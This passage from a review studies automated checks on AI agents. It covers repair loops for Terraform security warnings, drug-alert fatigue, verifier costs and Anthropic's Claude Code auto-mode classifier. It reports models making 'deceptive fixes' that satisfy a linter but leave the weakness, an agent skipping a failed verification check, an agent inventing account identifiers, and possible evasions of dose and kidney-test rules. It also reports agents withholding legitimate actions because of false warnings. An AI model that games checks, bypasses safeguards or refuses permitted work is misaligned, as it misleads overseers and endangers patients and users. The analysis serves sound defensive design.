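Losses are hard to count because one check can apply to several resources in a file. Suppose a file defines two storage buckets, and both pass the encryption check. The model restructures the file, and now one bucket passes and the other fails. Agyekum and Santos counted losses in two ways:

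- The loose count registers a loss if the check passed for at least one resource before the repair and fails for at least one afterwards. It includes the two-bucket case.
- The strict count registers a loss only if the check passed for every resource it applied to before the repair and fails for every one afterwards. It leaves out the two-bucket case, because one bucket still passes.

By the loose count, 823 runs (13.8%) lost at least one check along the way. By the strict count, 194 did (3.3%).

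Both counts have flaws. The loose count records a loss even when one bucket passes, the other fails, and the repair changes neither. The strict count would miss a repair that removed encryption from nine buckets out of ten. The choice of count can also change the conclusion. When the prompt included retrieved security guidance, Mistral had losses in 33% to 41% of runs by the loose count and Gemini in 2% to 5%, but neither had any by the strict count.

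The percentages also understate how often losses occur in runs where they were possible. The 5,968 runs contain only 4,440 repairs with a scan both before and after, so at least 1,528 runs had no repair in which a loss could show up. Excluding those runs would raise the rates to at least 18.5% by the loose count and 4.4% by the strict one.

Earlier studies reported only the best result so far, which hid such losses. If a file passes 20 checks at first, 26 after one repair and 22 after the next, the best result stays at 26 even though the latest file passes four fewer checks. A developer can deploy the version with the most passes, but that version may pass more minor logging checks than the original and have lost encryption.

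The main cause was restructuring. In 79% of the repairs with a loss by the loose count, and 68% by the strict count, the model had added, removed or replaced whole resources, and security settings disappeared in the process. Repairs with a loss changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others. Feedback of this kind lists what failed and leaves out what already passed, so the model gets no reminder of what to preserve. (Software assigned the causes by comparing file versions, and nobody checked its labels by hand.)

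By the loose count, 37% of the lost checks passed again later, usually after the next repair, so a single lost check is a poor reason to stop the loop.

Agyekum and Santos advise stopping after the third repair. The average file passed 73.2% of its checks in the first draft, 83.1% after the third repair, 83.4% after the fourth and 82.6% after the fifth. But a file leaves the loop once it passes every check, so the later averages cover fewer files (3,151 after the first repair and 1,029 after the fifth), and probably harder ones. This alone could explain the small drop after the fifth repair. Three repairs is a reasonable limit for these two models, but Chauhan's results suggest that newer ones may need only one or two.

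### Repairs that remove only the warning

Suppose the clinic's agent sets up a program that deletes expired files from a bucket called `clinic-records`. Its first draft gives the program this permission:

```
"Effect": "Allow",
"Action": "s3:DeleteObject",
"Resource": "*"
```

The asterisk lets the program delete any file in any bucket. In Checkov's rule list, CKV_AWS_355 forbids "*" as the resource for actions that an engineer could restrict to particular resources. The agent receives the error and changes the last line:

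```
"Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::*"
```

The resource is no longer a bare asterisk, so the policy satisfies the rule's wording. But the new value still matches every file in every bucket, so the rule's purpose, to limit what the program can touch, is defeated. A real repair would name the bucket:

```
"Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::clinic-records/*"
```

The model need not be trying to evade the check. The error was about an asterisk, and the model removed the asterisk.

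*TerraProbe* tried to measure how often repairs remove a warning and leave the weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each produced 96 repairs, 68 for modules from real projects and 28 for modules with a planted fault. Each model had one attempt per fault, so this was not a test of a loop. The repairs went through five layers of tests, with these results for Gemini:

| Test | Repairs that passed, of 96 |
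|---|---|
| Checkov no longer gives the target warning | 80 (83.3%) |
| Checkov gives no warnings at all | 10 (10.4%) |
| Terraform accepts the file as valid | 87 (90.6%) |
| Terraform can produce a plan | 38 (39.6%) |
| The plan can be compared with the original's | 37 (38.5%) |

The 10.4% is an unfair measure of the repairs because the models were prompted to fix only the target warning. Many of the plan failures also occurred because the test environment lacked software that the original modules needed, not because of the models' repairs.

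Reviewers then read the 37 repairs with comparable plans. All 23 repairs of planted faults were correct. Of the 14 repairs to real projects, 10 removed the warning but left the weakness, 3 were correct, and 1 did not remove the warning. GPT-4o left the weakness in 9 of 14 and Claude in 8 of 14. *TerraProbe* calls repairs that remove only the warning "deceptive fixes", a term that describes the result, not the model's intention.

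Deceptive repairs may be less common than this. With extra software installed, the reviewers could examine 31 more of Gemini's repairs to real projects, and none was deceptive. That lowers the deceptive share from 10 of 14 to 10 of 45, or 22%.

The other reason is that nine of Gemini's ten cases involve a rule that the paper calls CKV2_AWS_11 and describes as forbidding wildcard permissions. In Checkov's list, CKV2_AWS_11 is a rule about logging network traffic. The wildcard rules have other numbers and apply to every statement in a policy, so moving the asterisk to a different statement, as the paper describes, should not satisfy them. Either the number or the description must be wrong.

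Other work supports the general pattern better. *TerraProbe* cites an earlier GPT-4 system by Low and colleagues that cleared 84.7% of Checkov's alarms, but about a fifth of its apparent fixes produced invalid files or did not address the actual fault.

### Why a pass means less after the loop

Revising files until they pass can make more of them safe while making a pass weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a model writes 100 files and 45 pass the first scan. Of those, 40 are safe, so a passing file has an 89% chance of being safe. The other 55 are unsafe and go back to the model, which fixes 35 and only removes the warning from the other 20. All 100 files now pass, but only 75 are safe. The number of safe files has almost doubled, but the chance that a passing file is safe has dropped from 89% to 75%. Scanning again with the same linter would not help, because it cannot detect the problems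 in the 25 unsafe files.

Revising an action until the check passes is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A linter checks for signs of danger, such as an asterisk in a certain field. These signs are a fair guide to the danger as long as the model isn't writing to avoid them. But a revision loop accepts any edit that removes the sign, even if the danger remains.

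*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested four ways of using a code analyser's warnings to guide three models on ordinary programs, which makes 12 comparisons. In all 12, guidance significantly increased the share of programs that worked and had no warnings from that analyser, by 12 to 48 percentage points. On an independent security test, only two of the 12 improved significantly, by about 12 and 14 points. In 8.6% to 12.1% of the guided cases, the warning disappeared but the program was still insecure.

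Models also tend to act on false warnings. Developers often ignore these and leave their code alone, but a model may change a working server so that it accepts connections only from its own machine. The mistake appears only after someone deploys the server.

A file that does nothing useful can also pass, as Palavalli and Santolucito's empty file does. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites a finding that studies that rely only on an analyser overestimate security by a factor of 7 to 21, and that 37% to 60% of the "secure" programs did not work. It also describes a system that discards any revision that fails a functional test, including empty and broken files.

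Putting a checker inside the agent's loop as a gate doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Agyekum and Santos cite work by Chen and colleagues on general-purpose code, in which adding a security scanner as a gate increased hidden security losses from 12.5% to 20.8%.

### Remedies and their results

The simplest remedy is to rescan the whole file after every fix and compare the result with the previous version's. In *TerraProbe*, 9 of Gemini's 10 deceptive fixes set off a warning that the original file did not have, as did 16 of its 54 correct fixes. Holding back every fix that set off a new warning would have caught nearly all the deceptive ones and delayed 30% of the correct ones. The doubt about the misnumbered rule applies here too.

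The comparison has to track failures for each resource. Chauhan's tests compared lists of failed rules, so if one disk was already unencrypted, a repair that added a second unencrypted disk would not count as a new failure. A gate should also reject new comments that make the linter skip a rule, unless a person has approved them.

Comparing Terraform's plans before and after a repair shows what would change in the cloud account. The comparison alone did not expose any of *TerraProbe*'s deceptive fixes, because someone still had to judge whether the planned permissions were safe. The paper offers a short script that searches the plan for a resource of "*", and reports that it catches nine of the ten cases. But its developers had already seen those cases when they wrote it, and it looks only for a bare asterisk, so it would miss `arn:aws:s3:::*`, as the rule's wording does. A tool that calculates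 which files the program could delete would catch both versions. *TerraProbe* recommends such a tool but did not test one.

Stating a rule's purpose might also help. An instruction such as "the program must be able to delete files only in `clinic-records`" would make the second draft above clearly wrong. *TerraProbe* deliberately left the purpose out of its prompts and proposes adding it as a future experiment.

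The closest evidence is mixed. In Chauhan's study, adding the rule's number and description to the prompt lowered all three models' single-attempt success rates on Terraform, but raised Llama's from 45% to 95% on Kubernetes. Those prompts also required a rigid answer format, which may have caused some of the Terraform failures, and rule descriptions often leave out the rule's purpose. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that explanations written by a stronger model mainly helped models that were good at following instructions, and that on realistic tasks these explanations were not consistently better than the analyser's raw messages.

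Another option is to give the model errors from one checker and judge the final file with a different one. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* did this in its independent test and found that most of the apparent gains were not significant. The second checker identifies files that need a person's attention, but it doesn't make the code safer by itself. If its errors go back to the model, the model can revise the code to pass that check too.

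The held-back check must also be able to find problems that the first one misses. In the Terraform test by Vargas and colleagues, when the prompt included the required checks, every file that passed Checkov also passed Trivy, so holding Trivy back would have added nothing. A functional test or a calculation of actual permissions is more likely than another linter to be independent of the first check.

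Agyekum and Santos suggest locking the settings that already pass and warning the model when a repair breaks one, but they did not test either idea. Smaller edits should reduce accidental losses, but they are not necessarily better repairs. In Chauhan's study, the prompts with rule details produced the smallest edits on Terraform and the fewest verified fixes.

### Prescriptions and chemical procedures

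Comparable measurements are hard to find for agents that prescribe drugs or plan chemical syntheses. Agyekum and Santos hypothesize that two of their findings may hold outside infrastructure: large rewrites tend to cause losses, and each round of revision helps less than the one before. If the first holds in medicine, an agent that rewrites a whole treatment plan to remove one drug interaction could drop the folic acid that a patient on methotrexate needs.

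Agents have less room to satisfy drug-interaction rules by changing only the wording of an action. If the gate compares ingredient codes, the clinic's agent cannot get trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole past a warfarin rule by rephrasing the order. It has to change the treatment. The replacement can be risky because an agent that keeps substituting drugs until the checker finds nothing is more likely to end up with one that the knowledge base covers poorly.

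For example, the clinic's database might omit the disputed interaction between oral amoxicillin and warfarin, so amoxicillin would pass on the second attempt. Amoxicillin might still be the better choice, but the agent would get no prompt to order an extra clotting test.

Rules about doses and patient data are easier to satisfy without making the treatment safer. An agent could split an excessive dose into two orders, or meet a requirement for a recent kidney test by entering an old result with a new date. The gate can prevent this by adding up the doses in all current orders and reading test results directly from the laboratory's records.

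A chemistry agent could have the same coverage problem as the clinic's agent. If ChemCrow's ExplosiveCheck flags a compound, the agent might replace it with a closely related one that nobody has rated.

Cloud engineers can try a revised file in a test account before they use it, but a clinic can't test a revised prescription on anyone first. For drugs and chemicals, a gate could therefore send the case to a specialist whenever an agent responds to a rejection by proposing something the knowledge base does not cover.

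## What do false alarms and blocked actions cost?

Sending doubtful cases to a specialist helps only if the specialist has time for them and still reads them carefully. Hospitals have long had this problem with warnings from prescribing software. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of drug-interaction alerts and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

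An override isn't necessarily a mistake. If a patient has taken both drugs for years without trouble, the doctor may be right to go ahead. Researchers therefore compare the doctor's stated reason with the patient's record and with guidelines, and judge whether the override was appropriate. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of overrides. Where studies reported a type of alert separately, they gave these results:

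| Type of alert | Studies | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 7 | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 2 | 82–98% |
| Dose | 3 | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 4 | 12–88% |
| Patient's age | 3 | 14–57% |
| Drug interaction | 8 | 0–84% |

(These ranges come from the study-by-study results. The ranges in the paper's summary differ somewhat.)

Most of the allergy and duplicate alerts that doctors dismiss are false alarms, and Poly and colleagues suggest revising those alerts first. Results for interaction alerts vary too much for a general conclusion. In one intensive-care study, reviewers judged none of the dismissals appropriate, while in two others they judged more than 80% appropriate. Hospitals show different alerts and reviewers apply different criteria, and the study that found no appropriate dismissals did not report its criteria. Clinicians in general practice can also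 disagree with fixed rules. The clinician in the NHS study rejected 30% of the problems that prescribing indicators had flagged.

A doctor can also override an alert and still act on it. Steele, Eisert and colleagues (2005), in *The Effect of Automated Alerts on Provider Ordering Behavior*, studied a Denver clinic whose software warned about drugs that were risky given an abnormal or missing laboratory result. Clinicians went ahead with 91.7% of the orders that triggered a warning. But they ordered the relevant laboratory test in 51.1% of these cases, compared with 38.5% in the preceding months, when the same rules ran without showing anything. If the problem was a missing result, the share rose from 43% to 62%. A hospital that counted only overrides would have concluded that the alerts had almost no effect. (The clinic did not randomise anyone, so something else may have contributed to the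 change.)

### Alert fatigue and switched-off alerts

Coleman and colleagues describe alert fatigue as a mental state that develops when alerts take up too much time and energy. People who receive many false alarms learn to distrust alarms in general, and then dismiss the important ones too. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, overriding alerts can become a habit.

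This explanation is plausible, but researchers have rarely measured fatigue itself. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a measure, the number of alerts. Many studies treat a high override rate as a sign of fatigue, but Ray and colleagues point out that fatigued readers should dismiss all types of alert at similar rates. In one study they discuss, interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate, so doctors may have underestimated those alerts. Showing fewer of them would not correct that misjudgement, but stating the danger more clearly might. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline.

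Hospitals often respond to overrides by switching off the alerts that doctors dismiss most, or by showing only the severe ones. This can lower sensitivity too far. Coleman and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which people did worse with an automated aid than without one if the aid's sensitivity was below about 70%. That estimate is rough, with a confidence interval from 56% to 84%, but hospitals using Medi-Span averaged 66% on the Leapfrog test, which is within the interval.

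It's better to remove the causes of false alarms where possible. Some alerts are faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one meant for doctors admitting patients to hospital, which also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the record. Others lack information about the patient. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a comparison of two commercial systems on the same patients. The system that tailored its alerts to the patient's record produced 93% fewer alerts and had better sensitivity.

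Interaction alerts are widely used, but it is uncertain whether they prevent injuries. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight suitable controlled studies, with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed prescribing. The odds of the targeted harm were 14% lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from 44% lower to 34% higher. AHRQ is more positive about ordering software with decision support as a whole, citing moderate evidence that it reduces medication errors and low-strength evidence that it reduces injuries.

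### A hard stop for warfarin and an antibiotic

If doctors dismiss warnings, a hospital can block the order instead. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of this approach in Philadelphia, using the same drugs as in the clinic example, warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. In August 2006, Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues assigned 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals, most of them doctors in training, to one of two groups. In one group, a pop-up window blocked any order that would combine the drugs. In the other, pharmacists continued to phone prescribers about the bleeding risk.

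The researchers called the block a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians could get past it by phoning the pharmacy or stating that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weakened immune systems. Clinicians gave that reason only seven times.

The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the first group and 13.5% of the 148 alerts in the control group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them. Strom and Schinnar write that the first group was 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the odds. Clinicians repeated 43% of orders in the first group and 86.5% in the control group, a reduction of about half.

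The block worked best in the first three months, and its effect then declined steadily. The decline resembles alert fatigue, which the hospitals' other alerts may have caused. This alert alone is very unlikely to have caused it, because the 194 alerts went to 55 clinicians, an average of only about 3.5 each.

The trial was due to last seven months, but the university's ethics board ended it early because of delays to four patients' treatment:

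- One patient received the antibiotic three days late.
- A critically ill patient did not get the antibiotic as protection against infection.
- Two patients received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days.

The same board had been so sure the block would help that it at first questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four patients was harmed. However, the first group's alerts involved only 52 patients, so if the four were among them, about one in 13 had a delay.

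Nobody knows whether the block did more good than harm. Strom and Schinnar note that finding out would require checking for bleeding and other injuries in the records of patients who received both drugs. The main measure doesn't settle the question, because it counted not reordering as desirable even if the patient needed the drug, so the patient who waited three days for the antibiotic may well have counted as a success.

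Later work supports using hard stops sparingly. TechTarget reports on a review that included a study in which clinicians accepted hard stops, probably because they were rare. The reviewers recommend assessing possible harms and involving users in the design. The evidence for passive alerts, which don't interrupt the prescriber, is weaker. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, all the studies of passive alerts had positive results, but none was a randomised trial.

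### What a block costs an agent

Blocking an action can stop an agent from finishing its task and make it use more computing power. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in 2,970 simulated conversations with airline and retail customers. They used τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B.

Each model was tested in three setups. In the first, nothing checked its actions. In the second, the model also acted as a planner and as a verifier that reviewed each action using general criteria. In the third, the verifier's instructions also included the company's rules. If the verifier rejected an action, the agent received the reason and could try again, but after three rejections the last proposal went through anyway.

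The table compares the first arrangement with the third. A "clean" success means the agent completed the task without breaking a rule.

| | No verifier: all successes | No verifier: clean | Verifier with rules: all successes | Verifier with rules: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
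| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The best clean result in any arrangement was 5.3%. The agents did no better without a verifier, so the figure is low because they were poor at the tasks, not because of the checking.

In tests by Sah and colleagues, a block alone seems to have made little difference to whether agents finished their tasks. Across both arrangements with a verifier, agents succeeded in 21.3% of conversations without any rejection or error, and in 18.7% of those with only a rejection. Success fell to 7.7% when a rejection and a technical error occurred in the same conversation. The paper also reports that agents rarely recovered from a block. After a rejection based on the company's rules, GPT-OSS-20B completed 20.9% of airline tasks, but its overall success rate was only 23.3%. In retail some recovery rates were zero, though one of these is based on only three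 rejections.

The paper reports that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant actions in retail. This is hard to reconcile with the audit, which found invented or untraceable identifiers in 93.7% of that model's retail conversations. The 94.1% probably excludes violations the verifier did not recognise. In one conversation without a verifier, the customer declined to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and gained access to an account. A verifier that only reads text has trouble telling whether an identifier came from the customer, the database or the model. Sah and colleagues propose a gate that rejects any identifier missing from earlier tool results, a condition that ordinary software could check exactly.

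Adding a verifier raised token use, the amount of text the model reads and writes, to between 2.0 and 2.8 times its previous level. In the airline tasks, GPT-OSS-20B went from about 32,500 tokens per conversation to 90,100. Much of the increase comes from using a language model as planner and verifier, so a rule-based gate would avoid that part and add only the tokens used in retries. The rule that let the last proposal through had little effect. It applied in 28 of the 1,980 conversations with a verifier, and only one of those succeeded.

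Gates can disrupt ordinary work far more when their rules are too broad. One such rule in *NOMOS*, on messaging, cut task completion from 57.1% to 14.3%.

### Do agents grow tired of warnings?

A direct test would give an agent hundreds of false warnings followed by a true one, and measure whether its response had weakened. Existing experiments cover only parts of this, and suggest that models have different weaknesses from doctors.

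Repeating a warning helped in an experiment in *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026). The agent could read records and then travel back in time once to change something, but it could not change any fact it had read. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 often read the record they needed to leave unread. A one-sentence reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of these mistakes, and the same reminder on every record prevented most of them. The reminder did not help the much older GPT-4o-mini. Because the reminder was always true, the experiment doesn't show how models respond to repeated false alarms.

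Agents can also take false warnings too seriously. An agent might cancel a treatment because of a false alert that a doctor who has learned to distrust alerts might dismiss. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that false warnings planted in untrusted text can make agents withhold legitimate actions, and that instructions to put caution first can make this worse. Checking where a warning came from helped in the settings tested.

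A model can notice that a tool is wrong and still rely on it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), researchers corrupted the results of search and code-running tools. When two Qwen models accepted a corrupted code result, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases. Across all the models tested, only 4.2% of the final answers that relied on corrupted results included a warning to the user.

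Some agents try to get around a check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent whose command to release software failed a preliminary check. The agent then retried with an option that skipped verification. Auto mode uses a second model, called a classifier, to block such actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve a dangerous action.

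The people who supervise agents seem to tire. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Ray and colleagues propose this kind of decline as a measure of fatigue.

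Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was making auto mode the default, and the testers were not risking projects of their own. But real users also turn protections off, much as hospitals do. About half of active command-line users had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off.

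### When to block, warn or ask

False alarms outnumbered true flags in the clinic's 1,000 invented orders, and the imbalance grows as dangerous actions become rarer. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. A checker with 95% recall flags 19 of the 20. If it also flags 5% of the 9,980 acceptable actions, it raises 499 false alarms:

precision = 19 / (19 + 499) = 3.7%

If a checker catches 95% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, the usefulness of its flags depends on how common dangerous actions are. If 20 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, it would raise 19 true flags and 499 false ones, so only about one flag in 27 would point to a real danger. If 1,000 were dangerous, the same checker would raise 950 true flags and 450 false ones, so 68% of its flags would point to real dangers. A hospital or company therefore can't tell from a checker's error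 rates alone how useful its flags will be.

Anthropic measured its classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and, separately, on 52 real actions that went dangerously beyond what the user wanted. A fast first stage, instructed to block when in doubt, flagged 8.5% of acceptable calls and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second stage then reasoned about the flagged calls, which reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Applied to the invented example, these rates give:

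| Checker | Dangerous actions flagged, of 20 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented checker | 19 | 499 | 3.7% |
| Anthropic, first stage only | about 19 | 848 | about 2% |
| Anthropic, both stages | about 17 | 40 | about 29% |

The second stage removes about 800 false alarms but misses roughly two more dangerous actions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage each kind of error does. With 499 false alarms for 19 true ones, blocking every flagged action is worthwhile if a dangerous action does more than 26 times as much damage as a needless block. With both of Anthropic's stages, that threshold falls to about 2.4 times.

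A needless block often does little harm to a coding agent's work. Anthropic writes that it usually leads to one retry, because the agent finds another way. Losing a production database is easily 26 times worse than a needless block, so even the invented checker should block deletions. At the clinic, a needless block might keep an antibiotic from a patient for three days, so the clinic should follow Leapfrog's advice and refuse outright only absolute contraindications. The low base rate does little harm for these rules, because nearly every order that matches them is dangerous.

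A warning is more suitable than a block when the action may be right but needs a further step, as when an agent orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient taking warfarin. The clinic could let the order through only after the agent adds a clotting test and proposes a lower warfarin dose. The patient gets the antibiotic without delay, and the agent can't ignore the warning.

Asking a person makes sense when a mistake would be serious and the checker lacks the information to decide, such as whether anyone still needs a database. But reviewers have limited attention. If each question took two minutes, the invented checker's 518 flags would take about 17 hours to review. A reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would stop only two or three of the 19 dangerous actions. The 57 or so flags from Anthropic's full classifier would take less than two hours. People may also read questions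 more carefully when they are rarer and more serious. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though plans may also need correcting more often.

Anthropic sends blocked actions back to the agent first, and involves the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An agent can also stop on its own. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, 2025) told agents to quit when they lacked confidence. On a scale from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.40 points, while helpfulness fell by 0.03.

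Stopping is harder to justify when nobody is there to take over. When Claude Code runs without a user to ask, it ends the process after repeated blocks, which is acceptable for an overnight coding job. But if the clinic's agent stopped at night with an infection untreated, it could cause the same kind of delay that ended the Philadelphia trial, so the clinic would need someone on call.

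## How should a checker's verdict be combined with the model's judgement?

When the clinic's agent orders a drug, the checker's verdict and the model's judgement will sometimes conflict, so the clinic has to decide in advance which one to follow.

The simplest designs treat the two verdicts as votes. The software can flag an order if either the checker or the model objects, which lets the model add flags but not dismiss the checker's. Or it can flag an order only if both object, which lets the model dismiss the checker's flags but not add its own. If the model can both add and dismiss flags, it makes the final decision, and the checker's verdict is only evidence.

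Suppose the checker flags 68% of hazardous orders and 5% of acceptable ones, and the model flags 70% and 2%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the model is no more likely to miss an order because the checker missed it. Under "either", a hazardous order gets through only if both miss it:

recall of "either" = 1 − (0.32 × 0.30) = 0.90

recall of "both" = 0.68 × 0.70 = 0.48

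The same reasoning gives a false-alarm rate of 1 − (0.95 × 0.98) = 6.9% for "either" and 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% for "both". If 100 of the clinic's 1,000 orders are hazardous, the designs compare as follows:

| What triggers a flag | Hazardous orders flagged, of 100 | False alarms, of 900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 68 | 45 | 60% |
| Model alone | 70 | 18 | 80% |
| Either | 90 | 62 | 59% |
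| Both | 48 | 1 | 98% |

"Either" catches 43 more hazardous orders than "both" but raises 61 more false alarms, so it is better if a missed hazard does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. This threshold is much higher when hazards are rare. If only 20 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, "either" catches about 9 more of them but raises 679 more false alarms, so it is better only if a missed hazard does more than about 79 times as much harm as a false alarm.

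### When the checker and the model miss the same cases

Assuming that the checker and the model make independent errors favours the "either" rule, because in practice both can miss the same hazard. If the patient's record omits a drug, neither can find its interactions. The model may also have learned about drugs from the same literature that the database's editors used, and so have the same gaps.

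The checker in the example misses 32 hazardous orders. The table shows what happens if the model catches fewer of those 32 while its overall recall stays at 70%:

| Share of the checker's misses that the model catches | Recall of "either" | Recall of "both" |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (independent errors) | 90% | 48% |
| 40% | 81% | 57% |
| 6% (the most overlap possible) | 70% | 68% |

In the last row, adding the checker catches no more hazards, because the model already catches everything the checker does. The checker still adds false alarms unless the model already raises the same ones. A clinic can measure the overlap by testing both on the same orders and counting the hazards that neither flags. Testing them separately gives only the two recall figures, which are the same in every row.

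There is some reason to expect the model and the checker to make different errors. Most of the model's failures in the NHS study came from misjudging the patient's situation, whereas checkers often fail because an entry or a piece of patient data is missing.

### Rules first, and a model for unclear cases

Asking a model about every action takes time and money, so some systems use one only where rules give no clear answer. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, intended mainly to stop attackers from hijacking an agent. Rules give each tool call a risk score from 0 to 1, based on the tool and its arguments. A call that drops a database, for example, scores 0.95. The system approves low-scoring calls and blocks high-scoring ones.

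For calls with scores in between, a separate model reads the agent's recent reasoning and classifies each call as safe, unsafe or uncertain. Uncertain calls get a further prompt to determine whether they came from the user's request or from instructions that an attacker planted. If more than 30% of the last 20 actions violated a constraint, the system sends even calls with low scores to the model.

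For a hazard checker, the risky part of this design is that it automatically approves orders with low scores. Suppose 30 of the clinic's 100 hazardous orders involve interactions missing from the knowledge base, so the rules give them low scores. However good the model is, the system can't catch more than 70, because the model never receives the other 30. A separate "not covered" verdict would help if orders with that verdict went to the model instead of being approved.

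### A model that applies retrieved rules

A model can also look up the relevant rules and apply them to the patient itself. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification*, built a system called PharmGraph-Auditor that works this way:

1. A language model divides the review of a prescription into small tasks, such as checking one drug's dose.
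2. Ordinary software writes the database query for each task, so the model can't invent a field that doesn't exist.
3. For doses, the software selects the rule that fits the patient most closely. It might look for a rule about the patient's exact age and kidney function, then for one about kidney impairment in general, and use the standard adult dose only if it finds neither.
4. A model writes a report based on the retrieved rules and lists any patient data it would need but doesn't have.

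Zhu and colleagues compared the system with the rule-based software that a hospital had maintained for over 20 years. They used the records of 100 inpatients and looked for five kinds of problem in each, which makes 500 checks. A pharmacist had identified 37 true problems. The recall and false-alarm rates in the voting example above come from this test. The counts below follow from the percentages that Zhu and colleagues report:

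| Reviewer | True problems found, of 37 | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's rules | 25 | 23 | 67.6% | 52.1% |
| PharmGraph-Auditor | 26 | 9 | 70.3% | 74.3% |
| Senior pharmacist, from memory | 17 | 0 | 45.9% | 100% |

PharmGraph-Auditor found only one more problem than the rules did, which is too small a difference to show that it has better recall. The reduction in false alarms from 23 to 9 is more convincing.

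The two systems also found different problems. The hospital's rules found none of the problems involving special populations, such as patients with poor kidney function, while PharmGraph-Auditor found most of them. Zhu and colleagues explain that these patient details are often in clinical notes and laboratory reports, where the rules can't use them. Flagging whatever either system flagged would therefore have caught more than the 25 problems the rules found, with up to 32 false alarms.

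Many of PharmGraph-Auditor's false alarms came from facts missing from its knowledge base. For example, hospitals routinely use saline to dissolve other drugs and flush intravenous lines. Package inserts don't list these uses as reasons to prescribe it, so the system reported that patients had no valid reason to receive saline.

The answer key favours PharmGraph-Auditor. The senior pharmacist produced the key by reviewing the records a second time with search results from the system's own knowledge base, so a problem missing from that knowledge base was more likely to be missing from the key. The pharmacist's perfect precision also means little, because the same person wrote the key.

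A second test measured how much the outside knowledge contributed. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote more than 1,000 prescriptions that deliberately violated package inserts:

| System | Recall | Precision | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| PharmGraph-Auditor | 0.95 | 0.79 | $0.0225 |
| Model given the complete insert | 0.76 | 0.58 | $0.0250 |
| Model alone | 0.52 | 0.39 | $0.0055 |

The inserts helped the model considerably, and retrieving only the relevant rules helped further and cost slightly less. However, the test included only errors that violated a written insert, which may partly explain why recall was 0.95 here and 0.70 on real records.

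### Should the model treat a rule as advice?

*PolicyGuard* tests how much freedom a model should have when it applies written rules. A second model, called the verifier, reviews each tool call that would change a customer's booking. It reads the conversation, the airline's policy and a checklist for that tool, which another model drafted from the policy. In the advisory version, the verifier may decide that a checklist item doesn't apply. In the strict version, it must block the call if any item is unmet.

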